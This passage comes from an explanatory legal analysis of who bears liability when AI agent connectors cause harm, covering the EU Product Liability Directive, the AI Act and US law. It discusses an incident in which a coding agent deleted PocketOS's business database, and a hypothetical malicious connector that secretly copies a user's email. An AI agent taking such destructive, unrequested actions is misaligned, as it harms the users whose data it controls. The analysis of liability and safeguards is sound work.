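A company that pays compensation may try to recover the money from a component's maker. The directive blocks this when the maker of a software component is a very small or small business and the company has agreed by contract not to seek recovery. Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this protection out, and that Germany considered existing contract law sufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI instead ask the connector's author for an indemnity in their directory terms.

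Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A connector deletes a person's private photos | Yes, if restoring them costs money or they have a financial value |
| It deletes files the person also uses for work | No |
| It deletes a company's customer database | No |
| It copies private email without changing it | Not by itself |
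| The person loses money but suffers no other damage | No |

The directive's text and recitals settle these limits. The recitals distinguish the destruction or corruption of data from a leak, and leave leaks to data protection law. They also exclude liability for privacy infringements or purely financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the exclusion of purely financial loss to JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear their losses from its AI agent. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injury to people, but not for money the agent loses.

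A manufacturer cannot use its contract to exclude or limit liability under the directive, so a $100 cap would not reduce a valid claim for destroyed private data. The manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability because an attacker exploited the defect. However, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so a user who ignored a clear warning might receive less.

### How far member states have got

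Each country has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that the EU corrected by one day. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, reported this progress:

| Stage in September 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
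| First steps, no published draft | 7, including France, Austria and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since adopted its law, which takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming to adopt theirs in the autumn. In countries that miss the deadline, a consumer normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and may have to rely on older product liability rules.

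National laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for claimants to use. Finland will also continue to exclude the development-risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product was released. Where the defence exists, it should offer little protection against a claim about ordinary prompt injection, because researchers have described such attacks publicly for years.

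### What the AI Act asks of tool suppliers

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower duty for connectors in high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. The supplier of a tool or component for such a system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

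Suppose a recruitment company sells an agent that ranks applicants, and the agent gets the applicants' records through another company's commercial connector. The two companies would need an agreement covering matters such as access to logs and notice of changes, though its exact contents are open to interpretation. By contrast, a coding agent that manages a database is not high-risk merely because it could delete the data.

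EU legislators have postponed these rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028 (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

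### US contract and negligence law

In the United States, a business's claim over a connector would usually begin with the contract. Courts generally enforce limits on liability between businesses, but many states make exceptions for intentional harm or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child who drowned at a city camp, California's Supreme Court refused to enforce an advance release from liability for gross negligence. A court might be more willing to enforce a liability cap between two companies.

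A claimant who sues for negligence has to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Many states have an economic loss rule, which often prevents a customer from suing in negligence for purely financial losses from a failed contract. The case can therefore depend on whether a court treats deleted data as property or as only a financial loss.

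A vendor can't always defend a default by showing that its competitors used the same one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios. Few other owners had supplied radios, but radios were available and would have let the crews hear a storm warning. A claimant could make the same argument against a vendor that left out an easily added confirmation step or an undo window.

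US product liability law has traditionally dealt with physical goods, and courts disagree on how far it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed after a teenager's death. None of these three cases concerned a connector, so we can only predict how they would apply to one. Some disputes may never produce a public ruling. OpenAI, for example, requires developers who haven't opted out to settle most disputes through individual arbitration.

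People who never accepted the vendor's terms, such as the drivers who had booked cars through PocketOS's customers, had not agreed to Cursor's liability cap. They would still have to show that the vendor owed them a duty, which is difficult when their only loss is time or money.

### PocketOS: a business that lost business data

PocketOS would have no claim under the revised directive, even if Railway's API was defective, because the company is not a natural person and used the data for business. The deletion also happened in April 2026, before the new rules applied. The Cyber Resilience Act would not compensate PocketOS either, so even in the EU the company would have to rely on contract law or national rules on fault.

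Under Anysphere's published terms, PocketOS would bear the loss if Crane, its founder, had let Cursor run commands automatically. If he had not, Anysphere could still rely on the cap on its liability. Crane could argue that Anysphere promised the guardrails it advertised for Cursor and failed to deliver them, but it is uncertain whether that argument would defeat the cap. PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic.

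PocketOS has a better argument for negligence against Railway, subject to Railway's contract. The dashboard's undo window suggests that a remedy was available, and the customer's loss on 13 April suggests that the danger was foreseeable, much as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Railway could point to its documentation and to PocketOS's handling of the token, and a court in many states could divide the blame and reduce the damages. Because Railway recovered the data, PocketOS would mainly be claiming for two days of disruption, a financial loss that the economic loss rule often excludes.

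The result could differ for a private person. Suppose that in 2027 an agent deletes someone's family photos from a hosting service with the same old API default, and nobody can restore them. The owner could bring a claim under the directive in a country that has adopted it, and the service could not rely on a liability cap. The owner would still have to show that immediate deletion made the service defective. An undo window in the dashboard would support that argument, because customers could reasonably expect the same protection elsewhere in the service. Under the directive, a later improvement to the API would not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

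### A consumer whose email a connector copied

Suppose that in 2027 a consumer in Germany installs a connector like postmark-mcp, and it secretly sends the developer a copy of every email. The consumer has lost privacy, but the original emails are intact. The directive does not cover a loss of privacy alone, even though the connector is clearly unsafe.

A claim could arise if the developer used a copied password-reset link to enter another account and delete private photos. The developer might argue that the connector was free, non-commercial open-source software. But the recitals treat software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial in most cases. It is open to interpretation whether this includes data that the developer takes secretly. In practice, it would be hard to find the developer and recover any money.

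Data protection law offers a more direct claim. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for damage, including non-financial damage, caused by unlawful use of their personal data. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of future misuse can count as non-financial damage, though the claimant has to prove the damage. People who wrote to the consumer could also claim if the developer copied their personal data. Like the consumer, they would have to identify the developer or show that another company had broken its own data protection duties.

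The consumer would naturally seek compensation from the host application's vendor, which is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. If the consumer found the connector on npm, the vendor probably did not consent to the connection in the directive's sense, and its terms leave third-party connectors at the user's risk. The consumer would have a better argument if the agent had suggested the connector from the vendor's own directory, especially if it was labelled "verified". Anthropic's caution that verification is not a security audit would weaken that argument, and a court would have to decide how much a consumer could reasonably infer from the label. Even if the argument succeeded, the consumer would have to show damage of a kind the directive covers, or bring a separate claim under contract, negligence or data protection law.
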